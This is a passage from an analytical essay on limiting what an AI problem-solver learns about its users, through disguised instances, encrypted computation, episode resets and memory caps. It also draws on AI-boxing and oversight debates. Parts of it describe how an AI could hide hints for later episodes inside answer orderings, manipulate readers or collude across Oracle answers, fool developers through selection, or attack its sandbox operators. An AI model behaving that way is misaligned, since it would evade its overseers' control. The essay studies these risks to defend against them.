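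- Is there a schedule that, whichever buses break down, somebody can repair for less than this?

A collapse to the third level would mean that questions with any number of layers could be rewritten with three. Complexity theorists generally believe that each level contains questions harder than any in the level below, so they take the theorem as strong evidence that no such disguise exists.

A related proof by Feigenbaum and Fortnow gives some idea of why. It covers disguises that replace an instance with several random instances of the same problem, all chosen before any is answered. Anyone can prove that a cheap schedule exists by producing one, but proving that none exists seems to take a much longer argument. If every scheduling instance could be turned into random ones that look alike whatever the original was, some fixed share of the random ones, say 30%, would have cheap schedules.

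A sceptic who knew that figure could disguise one instance many times over and ask an untrustworthy expert which versions have cheap schedules. The expert has to produce a schedule for every yes, so it can't fake a yes. It can falsely deny that a cheap schedule exists, but to mislead the sceptic it would have to do this at least once for nearly every disguise, and the share of yeses would fall noticeably below 30%. The sceptic could therefore trust the answers and use them to confirm that the original has no cheap schedule. If an NP-complete problem (one that is both NP-hard and in NP) had quick proofs of this kind, the hierarchy would collapse to its third level.

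Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, reached the same conclusion from a weaker assumption. They showed that the hierarchy would also collapse if some method could solve every instance of an NP-complete problem by putting questions, fixed in advance, to a program that is right about most of them.

The barrier rules out a general disguise for scheduling that is as clean as the one for logarithms. It doesn't rule out disguises that reveal a little more than the length, that a powerful enough solver could break in principle, or that work only for the kinds of instance the institute has.

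### Several solvers that can't communicate

Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum got around the barrier by using several solvers. In one model in *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990), the solvers may conspire beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start. For any yes-or-no problem whose instances are *n* bits long, *n* + 1 solvers are enough.

The institute rewrites the problem as a polynomial that gives 1 for yes and 0 for no. It then draws a random line through the instance it cares about and asks each solver for the polynomial's value at a different point on the line. These values lie on a curve, which the institute uses to calculate the value at its own instance.

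Suppose a problem has two bits, and the answer is yes only if both are 1. The polynomial is *x*₁*x*₂. The institute's instance is (1, 1), and the institute again keeps only remainders after dividing by 11. It picks a random step, say (4, 7), and sends the first, second and third solvers the points one, two and three steps from (1, 1), respectively.

| Solver | Point received | Answer |
|---|---|---|
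| First | (5, 8) | 7 |
| Second | (9, 4) | 3 |
| Third | (2, 0) | 0 |

For a curve of this degree, the value at step zero is three times the first answer, minus three times the second, plus the third. That is 21 − 9 + 0 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer is yes.

Each solver sees a point equally likely to be any of the 121 possible points. But if the first two solvers share their points, they can subtract (5, 8) from (9, 4) to get the step, (4, 7), and then go back one step from (5, 8) to (1, 1).

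The number of solvers needed grows with the size of the problem. An instance of 1,024 bits would need 1,025. A later version described by Feigenbaum and Fortnow needs about *n*/log *n* solvers for an instance of *n* bits, or roughly 100 in this case. It can withstand *t* colluding solvers if the total number of solvers is about *t* times as large.

The worse difficulty is that the solvers no longer answer questions about schedules. They evaluate a polynomial at points like (5, 8), which don't correspond to any instance of the original problem. The general recipe for the polynomial adds up a term for each of the 2ⁿ possible instances, so evaluating it may be much harder than finding a schedule. (The method has to change the question as well as the number of solvers. Abadi and colleagues' result covers a single solver whatever it computes, and Feigenbaum and Fortnow's covers several solvers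 that answer the original question, if the institute chooses all its questions in advance.)

Some problems are already suitable polynomials. The permanent, a relative of the determinant, can count the ways to assign *n* drivers to *n* shifts, one driver per shift, when not everyone can work every shift. Its disguised instances are also permanents, but of random matrices.

The institute may also want proof that the answers are right. Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup, in *Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, showed that several solvers can prove an answer without learning the question, for a very large class of problems that includes all of NP.

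The solvers could be copies of one AI, since they are allowed to agree on a strategy in advance. But the institute couldn't then train the copies together on the points they had received, because that would recombine the points. A single solver could answer all the questions if the institute reliably erased its memory between them, a possibility the next section considers.

### Computing on encrypted data

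Another approach gives up perfect secrecy and relies on a cipher that nobody is known to be able to break. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer work on data it can't read. In a simple example, the institute wants someone to add 5 and 8. It adds the secret numbers 17 and 30 to them, respectively, and sends 22 and 38. The helper returns 60, and the institute subtracts 47 to get 13.

This trick works only for addition. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* describes a fully homomorphic scheme, which can handle any computation and keeps the result encrypted until somebody uses the secret key.

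The institute is betting that the solver can't break the cipher, which seems a less comfortable bet the better the solver is at mathematics.

A more basic limitation is that encryption hides the problem from whoever runs the computer, but not from a solver that itself runs in encrypted form. That solver still works on the real problem and can infer from the break rule whatever it would have inferred without encryption. The institute still benefits, because nothing the solver learns can be used outside the encryption. If the institute also never carries the solver's state over to the next problem, that knowledge goes no further.

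To keep the solver ignorant, the institute would have to put it outside the encryption, where it could only run a fixed program on data it can't read. Its intelligence would then be useful only for writing the program beforehand from a general description of the problem. An institute with enough computers could run that program itself, without encryption.

Paul Christiano's 2010 post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* instead proposes encrypting the AI's program, for the different purpose of using an untrusted AI without letting it affect the world. People run the encrypted program and destroy it when it has finished. An automatic test, also run under encryption, checks the output, and people first decrypt a single bit showing whether it passed. If a problem has only one correct answer and a program can verify it, people see the answer only if it is right. If there are several correct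 answers, the AI can still influence people through which one it gives.

Christiano argued that if running the AI had any effect an outsider could feasibly detect, the outsider could tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would mean the cipher was broken. The outsider would learn only the program's length. His version asked the AI to produce a second AI that was certifiably friendly. Commenters doubted that anyone could write a test for friendliness, and Christiano agreed that the test was the weak point. He was happy to give the AI any information about the world, so his box does not limit what the AI knows.

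He also noted that the known schemes were very inefficient. They have since improved a great deal but are still slow. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the running times of three neural networks with and without encryption on one H100, a processor widely used for AI.

| Network | Encrypted | Ordinary | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (classifies small images) | 0.62 s | 0.003 s | about 200 times |
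| BERT-Base (a small language model) | 36.1 s | 0.007 s | about 5,200 times |
| Llama 3 8B (a larger one) | 370 s | 0.03 s | about 12,000 times |

Much of the computation goes into multiplying the network's large matrices under encryption. Programmers also have to use polynomials in place of functions that the encryption can't compute directly. An encrypted number can go through only so many multiplications before it needs a slow refresh, and Llama needed 5,890 refreshes. Jayashankar and colleagues found a way to compress its encoded weights from 112 terabytes to about one.

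*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of 366 seconds on the same type of processor. In one layer they timed in detail, matrix products with the model's weights took roughly half the time and refreshes took a fifth. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the total for the whole model to 94.5 seconds on one processor and 25.3 seconds on eight. The one-processor time is still about 3,000 times as long as the ordinary run in the table.

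All the Llama times cover only reading a prompt of about 128 tokens and producing the first token of the reply. An institute that sends weekly batches could wait a few minutes for that, but a capable solver may need to write a long chain of reasoning. Even at one second per token, 100,000 tokens would take more than a day, and Llama 3 8B is tiny by the standards of late 2026.

### Renaming and rescaling

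The institute could also use easier disguises that don't come with a proof, such as shuffling the names of the variables, changing the units, or adding constraints that don't affect the answer.

Renaming does little if the solver was never told what the names meant. At most it might stop the solver from recognising the same bus network from one week to the next, but the network's shape still identifies it. A station with the same list of distances to all the others is probably the same station, and software can match renamed copies of almost any network that arises in practice.

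Changing the units is even easier to undo. Suppose the institute multiplies all the times in the bus problem by 7, so that the limits of 240, 540 and 840 become 1,680, 3,780 and 5,880. The trip times were whole minutes, so with many trips their largest common divisor was almost certainly 1, and now it is 7. The solver can divide by 7 to recover the original numbers.

The institute could use a different multiplier for each constraint and each variable, but some ratios would stay the same. For example, two constraints on two variables might have coefficients 2 and 3 in the first and 4 and 9 in the second. If the institute multiplies the constraints by 5 and 7, and the variables' coefficients by 2 and 10, the coefficients become 20 and 150 in the first and 56 and 630 in the second. The product of the first and last coefficients divided by the product of the middle two is 1.5 both before (18/12)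 and after (12,600/8,400). The institute also can't freely rescale yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a driver works a certain block.

Redundant constraints are a kind of decoy. If a block's length is at most 840 and its working time is at most 600, their sum is at most 1,440, and the institute could add that as a third rule. The solver can test whether a suspicious rule is redundant by leaving it out and checking whether the other rules allow anything that breaks it. Optimisation software often removes redundant constraints anyway, to save time.

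Cryptographers have proposed stronger disguises for linear programs, which are optimisation problems with only linear constraints and costs, and other cryptographers have broken several of them. One idea is to mix the equations together. Suppose the real ones are

*x* + *y* + *z* = 10 and *x* + 2*y* + 4*z* = 16,

and the institute sends these combinations of them:

3*x* + 4*y* + 6*z* = 36 and 4*x* + 5*y* + 7*z* = 46.

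Ordinary elimination reduces both pairs to *x* − 2*z* = 4 and *y* + 3*z* = 6. The mixing hides how the institute originally wrote its rules, which may be useful, but it doesn't hide which solutions the rules allow.

The institute could also mix the variables. But linear programs usually require every variable to be zero or more, and the only mixtures that preserve this requirement in both directions are reorderings and rescalings, so the institute would be left with the weaker disguises.

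Translating the problems into a common form may be more useful. NP-complete problems can all be translated into one another, so the institute could send every problem as an integer program and stop labelling its 16 families. But timetabling and graph colouring would still produce different patterns of repeated constraints, similar to those that helped experts work out what the problems in the MIPLIB library were for.

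### What still shows

None of these methods hides everything the solver could observe about the institute's requests. The row for encrypted computation describes what the computer's operator sees, because a solver running inside the encryption sees the whole problem.

| Disguise | Problem type | Size | Number of requests | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random instance | visible | visible | visible | reveal nothing if the solver can check its own answer |
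| Several solvers | visible | visible | visible to each solver | reveal the answer if the institute announces it |
| Encrypted computation | the model is visible | input length and running time are visible | visible | visible only if the institute sends them unencrypted |
| Renaming and rescaling | usually recognisable | visible, apart from padding | visible | almost as revealing as without a disguise |

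The proofs treat a problem's size as harmless to reveal, but the number of stations was nearly enough to identify one of the six timetabling networks described earlier. The institute could pad its problems to a few standard sizes. With four sizes, each problem's size could reveal at most 2 bits, and the sizes of a year's problems could reveal at most about 27 bits in total if their order carried no information. With a single standard size, size would reveal nothing, but every problem would take as much computation as the largest.

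The institute can hide the number of requests by using the padded batches described earlier. Verdicts are harder to hide, because the solver can still compare the accepted schedule with the rest after they are rescaled.

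## Forgetting: separate episodes, memory limits and retraining

The solver can learn the institute's agenda from a thousand problems mainly because it can remember them. If it started each problem afresh, it could not count how many had been about scheduling.

### A limit on what the solver can carry

If the state that the solver carries from one problem to the next consists of *b* bits, it has 2^*b* possible values. The counting argument for observations applies to states too, so by any of the earlier measures the state can contain at most *b* bits of information about the secret:

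*I*(*X*;*M*ᵢ) ≤ *b*.

This holds for every secret, however clever the solver is. In the earlier example of an agenda that sometimes changes in January, 20 years of history contain about 38 bits. A solver that could carry only 10 bits into each new year would start the year knowing at most 10 of them.

But even one megabyte of memory, enough for a long novel, holds 8 million bits, about 550 times the 14,560 bits in the institute's yearly ceiling. A memory cap is therefore useful only if it keeps the state tiny, and even a tiny state can be enough for the AI to learn about people.

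Take the example with two agendas, where 60% of the problems concern scheduling under power grids and 40% under drug design. Suppose the solver remembers nothing except one number between 1 and *m*. It adds 1 after a scheduling problem and subtracts 1 after any other, staying put when it reaches either end. Under power grids, upward steps are 1.5 times as common as downward ones, so in the long run each value is 1.5 times as likely as the one below it. If the solver guesses power grids whenever its number is in the upper half, its chance of being wrong is

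1 / (1 + 1.5^(*m*/2)).

| Bits carried forward | Possible values (*m*) | Chance of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | 4 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 | 16% |
| 4 | 16 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.15% |

Five bits is less memory than a computer normally uses for a single letter, and cleverer rules do even better with the same amount. An institute that wants its solver to forget should therefore aim to let it carry nothing over.

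### Ending the episode

An *episode* is a run of the solver that ends when its working state is erased. If each problem gets its own episode, the solver in the two-agenda example guesses wrong 40% of the time on the thousandth problem, just as it does on the first. Separate episodes also prevent the solver from reading the whole agenda from the careless clerk's filing code, which spelled it out in the families of three problems. The solver sees only one of the three families in each episode, which raises its chance of naming the agenda from 1 in 1,024 to at most 1 in 64.

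Separate episodes also hide the order of the problems and the size of each batch, because the solver sees only one problem in each episode. They let one solver replace several in the disguise that sends points on a random line to solvers that can't communicate. Each of three episodes could evaluate one of the three points, so the solver wouldn't have two points to compare in any episode.

Forgetting doesn't hide anything contained in a single problem. The AI would see the break rule every time it was given the bus problem, and in the last episode of the search for the right weight on split shifts, it would still see the weight, 181.

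*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses episodes for a different purpose, to stop an Oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, from manipulating people through its answers. In the paper's first design, the operators usually shut the Oracle down with no reward and only then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system checks it against what later happens in the world and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. The Oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers.

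They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, where publishing a prediction changed the profit. The network's error fell to zero for the predictions nobody read but not for the others, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody read the prediction. A solver of formal problems wouldn't have this drawback, since reading a proof doesn't make it less valid. If the institute left 1% of its answers unread and trained the solver only on those, about ten verdicts a year would reach it, and these could carry at most 32 bits, compared with 3,170 for a full year of verdicts.

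However, these episodes limit what the Oracle can be rewarded for, not what it remembers. The network in the experiment kept its weights from one unread answer to the next, because it could not have learned otherwise. An institute that wanted the Oracle to forget would have to build that in separately.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets the Oracle choose only from a short list of safe answers, and rewards each answer separately. An Oracle that cared about later rewards might give a series of answers that are harmless alone but dangerous together. Two Oracles could do the same if each supplied half of an answer, such as 5 of the 10 bits needed to pick one of 1,024 possible answers. To prevent the two from colluding, the operators should check the first Oracle's half, reward it and terminate it before they start the second.

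Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A service that designs one bridge has no obvious need to know what its client asked for last month. Such services are therefore well suited to forgetting past requests, provided nobody combines their records afterwards.

### What a reset leaves behind

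Erasing the working state is the easy part. Information can survive in several other places and find its way back.

| Where it survives | How it returns to the solver | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | they contain it if anyone has trained on the traffic | reload the original copy |
| Caches of earlier computations | a repeated problem runs faster | clear them, or hide running times |
| Notes and shared files | the solver opens them in a later episode | remove access |
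| Logs | developers train a later version on them | delete them |
| Earlier answers | the institute includes them in new problems | rewrite them in a standard form |

An institute that wants to improve last year's bus schedule will naturally send that schedule along with the new problem. This shows the solver which schedule the committee accepted, even if the committee never reported its choice.

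A solver could also use its answers to store information for later episodes. A schedule with 20 blocks can list them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, so the order alone can hold 61 bits of unrelated information. The solver could learn to leave itself useful hints this way without planning to, if its training rewarded good results over several episodes. This is another reason to reward each answer separately. Sorting the blocks by starting time would remove all 61 bits, but not hints hidden in the choice between equally good schedules.

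Logs can spread further than anyone intended. In July 2026, at least 200 conversations with Anthropic's Claude, including résumés and health details, appeared in Google's search results, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up*. Users had shared the chats themselves, but anyone gathering web pages to train a model could have collected them.

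### How much the weights can hold

Retraining combines information from episodes that resets had kept separate. The guarantee that a solver knows nothing beyond its inputs assumes that its starting state doesn't depend on the secret. If developers train the next version on this year's log, that version's starting state depends on all 1,000 problems. In the two-agenda example, a solver could be wrong 40% of the time all year and its successor wrong only about once in 12 billion times. Some products retrain this way by design, such as the code editor that retrains on accepted suggestions within hours.

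Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings to measure how much they could store (*How much do language models memorize?*). Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The improvement in prediction, measured in bits, shows how much the model has stored. As the amount of data grew, storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model's weights). Keeping each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

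Other methods give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when models saw each fact 1,000 times, and 0.7 bits after compressing each parameter to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter using random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range.

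The disagreement hardly matters for the institute. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the yearly ceiling of 14,560 bits would fit into about 4,000 parameters, and the agenda would fit into three. The smallest model that Morris and colleagues measured had about 80,000 parameters and could store more than 20 times the ceiling. A solver with a billion parameters could store about 250,000 times the ceiling, or 55,000 times at the lowest estimate.

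These are capacities, and a model that sees each problem once will probably retain much less of it. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise it until they reach capacity. With more data, the models begin to learn general patterns and store less about particular examples. They also concluded that most modern language models are trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average example was included.

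That would reassure somebody worried about one document, but it's less reassuring for the institute, because its agenda is a general pattern in its problems. A model could forget every individual problem and still have learned that this client mostly wants schedules. Morris and colleagues deliberately separate such general knowledge from memorisation, so a low memorisation score wouldn't show that the agenda was safe.

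### Private training and unlearning

Training can also limit what each example contributes. The usual method is *DP-SGD*, a differentially private version of the standard way to train neural networks. It repeats four steps:

1. For each example in a small batch, calculate the gradient, meaning the change to the weights that would most improve the model on that example.
2. Shrink any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no example can move the weights far.
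3. Average the gradients and add enough random noise to obscure any one of them.
4. Adjust the weights by the result.

Each round has a small privacy loss, and the losses combine in the way described earlier for repeated queries.

*VaultGemma* (2025) presents a billion-parameter language model from Google's Gemma family, trained with differential privacy from the start. At its release it was the largest privately trained model whose weights anyone could download. Its developers warn that adding privacy only in fine-tuning, the last stage of training, can give a false sense of security, because the data from earlier stages remain exposed. Private training also reduces a model's quality. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines one aspect of this, a model's tendency to state falsehoods.

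The guarantee covers individual data points, so it would protect single problems much better than the agenda they share. To protect the agenda, the developers would have to count the institute's whole year of data as one example and limit its total effect on the weights. That works only if many other institutes contribute data too, since otherwise the noise would drown out what the solver was supposed to learn.

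If training has already happened, the remaining option is *machine unlearning*, which tries to turn the model into what it would have been without certain data. The sure way is to retrain the model without that data. Developers can reduce the computation this takes by splitting the data among, say, ten smaller models and combining their answers, so that deleting one record means retraining only one of the ten. Quicker methods adjust the finished weights until the model no longer produces the unwanted information. It's hard to show that such a method has removed the information and not just suppressed it, and a little further training can sometimes bring it back.

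Unlearning also requires specifying what to forget. That is easy for a person's medical record but hard for the agenda, which is spread over every problem the institute ever sent. The institute would do better to keep a copy of the original weights and restore it.

### Choosing between versions

Even if the institute erases the solver's state after each problem, deletes the logs and never trains on the solver's traffic, its developers look at what the solver produces and build another version if they dislike it.

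In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop optimisation". It favours versions that fool the developers. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than training a model directly on human approval, partly because it acts less often, but they don't say how much weaker.

As a rough estimate, keeping one of *N* versions carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information, so picking the best of 16 training runs carries at most 4 bits. If the developers chose among eight versions every three months for five years, their 20 choices would carry at most 60 bits. A committee's verdicts over the same five years could carry almost 16,000 bits.

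Selection also has a limited ability to produce rare properties. If a proportion *p* of versions have some property, the chance that the one chosen from *N* versions has it is at most *N* times *p*, because at least one of the *N* must have it. If only one training run in a million would, by luck, produce a solver with a detailed understanding of the committee's blind spots, choosing among 16 runs raises the chance to at most 16 in a million. Selection is more likely to pick up common flaws, because at least one of the 16 versions will often have a flaw that makes it attractive, as with the eight candidate answers earlier, and the developers may well pick that version. The effect can also build up if each round starts from the previous winner.

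All this counts only the information in the choice, but developers who debug a solver also rewrite its code, its reward or its training problems, and those edits can carry far more. A line of 40 characters can hold about 260 bits. Most of those bits presumably concern programming, but a line that penalises long gaps because the committee disliked them also gives the next version information about the committee.

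### Trusting someone else to forget

An institute that uses a commercial model depends on the company's storage and training rules, which can change quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic began letting enterprise customers of its Mythos and Fable models keep prompts and responses on their own servers, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Some customers apparently prefer to send less data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* describes growing worry about customers' intellectual property.

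A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to settle whether a model has learned from its users. On 23 September 2026, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, Anthropic announced that its agents had found a long array of repeats in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The array lies beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents had spent 21 hours examining enzymes of this kind. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

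Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that the team had not published its findings but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. In an interview in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre said Claude could also access parts of the team's Google Drive and its Slack messages. Those files and messages would have remained there after a chat ended.

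Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" and worried that the team's information had helped train later models. Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he can't demonstrate it. He finds it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

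Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), supports the company's account. It states that transcripts of the agents' sessions show Claude reading the DNA directly and noticing the repeats, and it attributes this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Biologist Seth Shipman told The New York Times that many researchers already knew about these systems, which also makes an independent discovery easier to believe.

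Still, a session transcript can't rule out an influence from training, because something a model learned earlier needn't appear as a step in its work. A useful hint could also be very small. The agents had narrowed more than 200,000 enzymes to 3,500 candidates, and identifying one of those takes less than 12 bits, which would fit into four parameters. There is no evidence that Claude had such a hint, but a user has no practical way to check, and Anthropic's statement about its training is the best evidence available.

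Mestre wants companies to publish clear retention rules, ask for explicit consent, keep the data a model receives during use separate from its training data, and let users audit which connected services an agent can access. An institute with its own copy of a restricted solver could enforce all of this itself.

### What forgetting costs

A solver that forgets will repeat its mistakes. If its schedules keep breaking an unwritten rule, the institute has to include that rule in every later problem. The institute also has to resend the bus network each time, whereas a solver with a memory would need only the latest change. These longer problems take more computing time to read and reveal more within each episode.

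Longer episodes let the solver carry what it learns through one week or one project, but they also give it more problems to compare. In the two-agenda example, the solver's chance of a wrong guess stays at 40% if the institute resets the solver after every problem. By the end of each episode, that chance falls to 19% with weekly resets and to 2.2% with a reset every five weeks.

For a project like the ten-step search for a weight, a single episode covering all the steps seems reasonable. The solver could then reuse its earlier schedules, but it would also see how the institute changed its mind.

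The institute could also remember for the solver. For example, it could keep a public list of 16 methods for starting a schedule, note which one worked best last time, and name that method in the next problem. The solver would then get some benefit from experience through a message of at most 4 bits. The cap on memory is useful here because the institute can read the whole message before sending it.

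The solver can learn more general skills by practicing on computer-generated problems. These problems reveal nothing about the agenda if the designers set up the generator without reference to it. However, the designers will be tempted to adjust the generator until its problems resemble the institute's own. Choosing among 1,024 settings for that purpose could put all 10 bits of the agenda into the solver's weights before it has seen any real problems.

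## What keeping the solver ignorant costs, and whether it is worth it

All these protections burden the institute, which has to wait for batches, pay for decoys, and resend the whole bus network because the solver doesn't retain it. Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection in a reply to *Thoughts on Human Models*. He argued that to be useful, an AI needs information about what people want, so an AI that lacks it will always perform worse.

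### Useful behaviour takes bits

An AI could behave in a vast number of ways, and people want very few of them. Each bit of information about what they want halves the number that remain. An instruction to prefer plans with little impact on the world supplies only a few bits, because it barely specifies what to do. The AI also has to interpret the bits correctly. Shah worried that a rule strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would produce an AI that never did anything, because the AI would treat a weak hint as a complete instruction. He thinks the most useful AI will be the one that gets the most bits about people's wishes and interprets them correctly, so it will understand people very well.

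This argument is weak for a narrow task with a checkable answer. Suppose the institute wants the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. Writing down a 300-digit factor takes about 1,000 bits, but nobody has to supply those bits, because the number already determines its factors. The solver can compute them, and the institute can check the answer by multiplying, without the solver needing any information about people.

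The argument is much stronger for an open-ended task, such as designing a transit system that a city's residents will like. Suppose the specification leaves out ten yes-or-no preferences, like whether elderly passengers would rather walk further or change buses. Then 1,024 designs may satisfy the specification equally well, and the solver has no reason to choose the one residents would like best.

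People can supply some of the missing bits after the solver has finished. If it returns eight varied designs and a committee picks one, the committee supplies up to 3 bits, and the solver learns nothing from the choice if the committee keeps it private. But each further bit doubles the number of designs the committee has to examine, so choosing afterwards can settle a few details but can't make up for a vague goal. Supplying all ten bits this way would take 1,024 designs.

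Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this, noting that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about and that copying parts of human thinking may be the best way to perform well on some tasks. Shah adds that most safety proposals that seem to avoid human models, such as sandboxes and limits on impact, are supported only by arguments that an AI would be safe, not that it would be useful. He thinks tools with formal specifications, which would include the solver, might be an exception, but expects them to be of limited use.

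He also doubted that avoiding human models would help if somebody else built a more useful AI that had them. Preventing that would take strong global coordination, or a developer so far ahead that it could use its own AI to stop the others. That AI would have to help without considering how people would react to its plans. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to make the whole world safer this way, but it matters less to an institute that only wants to protect itself from its own solver.

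### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

In their conversation, published in August 2021, Garrabrant made three claims that he thought were each plausible but uncertain: an AI might be able to do scientific work without modelling people, such work might be enough to make the world much safer, and this approach might be less risky than the alternatives.

His case for lower risk was that helpful modelling of people is hard to tell from manipulation. He thought that with 20 years of serious work, inspectors might at least learn to tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or about people. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. He imagined checking for something like mutual information between the AI's internals and people, but thought the right measure had yet to be invented.

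He also thought the approach was neglected. Most safety proposals have an AI learn from people's judgements or infer what people want from their behaviour, so human models are part of the basic design. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that some of the technical results might still work if an algorithm replaced the human feedback.

The institute's numbers partly support Shah's reply that an AI's task matters more than the source of its feedback. A single time limit in the bus problem can carry 10.5 bits, more than three times as much as the verdict on the finished schedule. But a solver that knows nothing about people can interpret the verdict more easily than the time limit.

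Shah thought it was worth overseeing an AI's reasoning even though this reveals information about the overseers, because he expected the overseers to be able to prevent manipulation. He preferred using AI for physics and engineering to using it for sales and marketing, but was somewhat more pessimistic than Garrabrant about all three claims. He guessed that a plan based on human oversight was more than 100 times as likely to work as one without it.

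He was also more worried about ignorance as a safeguard for very capable systems. A physics AI with goals of its own might want more resources, so it would have a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and might do so quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on ignorance forever. A member of the audience pointed out that an AI might also reason about agents in general and attack whoever was running its sandbox, without knowing that they were human. No limit on leakage would prevent such an attack. Garrabrant found this possibility worrying too, though less so than an AI reasoning about humans.

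Much of the disagreement is about how well people will be able to oversee AI. Shah was fairly optimistic and wanted to improve a plan he thought likely to work. Garrabrant thought no existing plan was likely to work, so he wanted researchers to explore approaches with different and less well understood risks. For the institute, oversight and ignorance are partly compatible, because people can check every answer without telling the solver what they thought of it. They conflict when people also want to correct how the solver reasons.

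### Secrets that can't be replaced

Paul Christiano objected to relying on the AI's ignorance at all. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, he compared it to "security through obscurity", keeping a system safe by hiding how it works. The hidden facts stay the same while the AI gets better at working them out. He preferred methods that would be safe even if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training.

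Cryptographers keep a cipher's key secret rather than its design, partly because they can replace a key that leaks. The institute's agenda is somewhat like a key, since the institute can change it. But people can't stop getting tired or overlooking certain kinds of mistakes, so a solver that learns these facts can use them indefinitely.

The objection applies less to a proven limit on leakage. If a channel can carry at most 10 bits about the secret, even a cleverer solver can't extract more. But the proof covers only the channels people have identified, and a cleverer solver is more likely to find ones they missed. It may also make better use of the 10 bits.

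Christiano conceded that hiding information defeats some specific arguments for expecting failure. For example, an AI might learn to give the answers people would give, instead of honest ones, by reusing a model of people it had built for another purpose. An AI with no information about people would have no such model. But an AI could also learn to do this from the training questions and answers, which already reveal how people see the world, and he doubted that hiding other information could prevent that. He was willing to revisit hiding information if other approaches failed, but was "not nearly that desperate yet".

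### How much valuable work passes Dalrymple's test?

*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* claims that a carefully sandboxed AI with carefully chosen data doesn't have to perform any worse. A commenter replied that this was hard to reconcile with Dalrymple's test, which allows only inputs that would be just as likely in a universe of octopus-like minds.

The commenter's example was designing a faster processor. The AI would need detailed knowledge of current chip factories, the available tools, and the compilers that turn programs into machine instructions. It would also need a description of what counts as a working processor, and preferably a chance to discuss tradeoffs with its users. A more capable AI could also design the factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The commenter thought at most a few very narrow parts of this work would be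 the same in a universe with different physics. The post's author conceded this might be a big problem, but still wanted experiments to find out how much a sandboxed AI could do.

Some tasks don't require the solver to know about people. In the discussion after Garrabrant and Shah's conversation, an audience member suggested looking for problems that a computer with unlimited power could solve by trying every possibility, such as winning at Go. The statement of such a problem contains everything needed to solve it. Garrabrant hoped that people could turn parts of building a quantum computer into mathematical questions of this kind.

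The same approach might work for part of the processor. Arranging components to keep the wires between them short is a geometrical problem, and the solver could write a program for it and test it on random circuits. The institute would then run the program on its real circuit without showing that circuit to the solver. The program would probably do worse than one designed for the real circuit, because real circuits have patterns that random ones lack. People would still have to do everything else, including deciding which arrangement problem was worth solving.

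Another commenter doubted that tools for proving theorems would change the world much. That seems too pessimistic, since a faster way to multiply matrices would be useful almost everywhere. But a restricted solver's value depends heavily on how well people can translate what they want into problems of this kind. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even a system excellent at proving theorems or building things atom by atom wouldn't obviously lead to a good future.

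### Ten bits can be harmless or dangerous

Whether keeping the solver ignorant is worthwhile also depends on what the solver would otherwise learn. Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider, in *When Not All Bits Are Equal*, compare a ten-digit bank PIN with a ten-digit telephone number. Each contains about 33 bits, but leaking the PIN does far more harm. The number of bits can also depend on the format. In one of their examples, the location of the same house takes 129 bits as a postal address and 69 as map coordinates.

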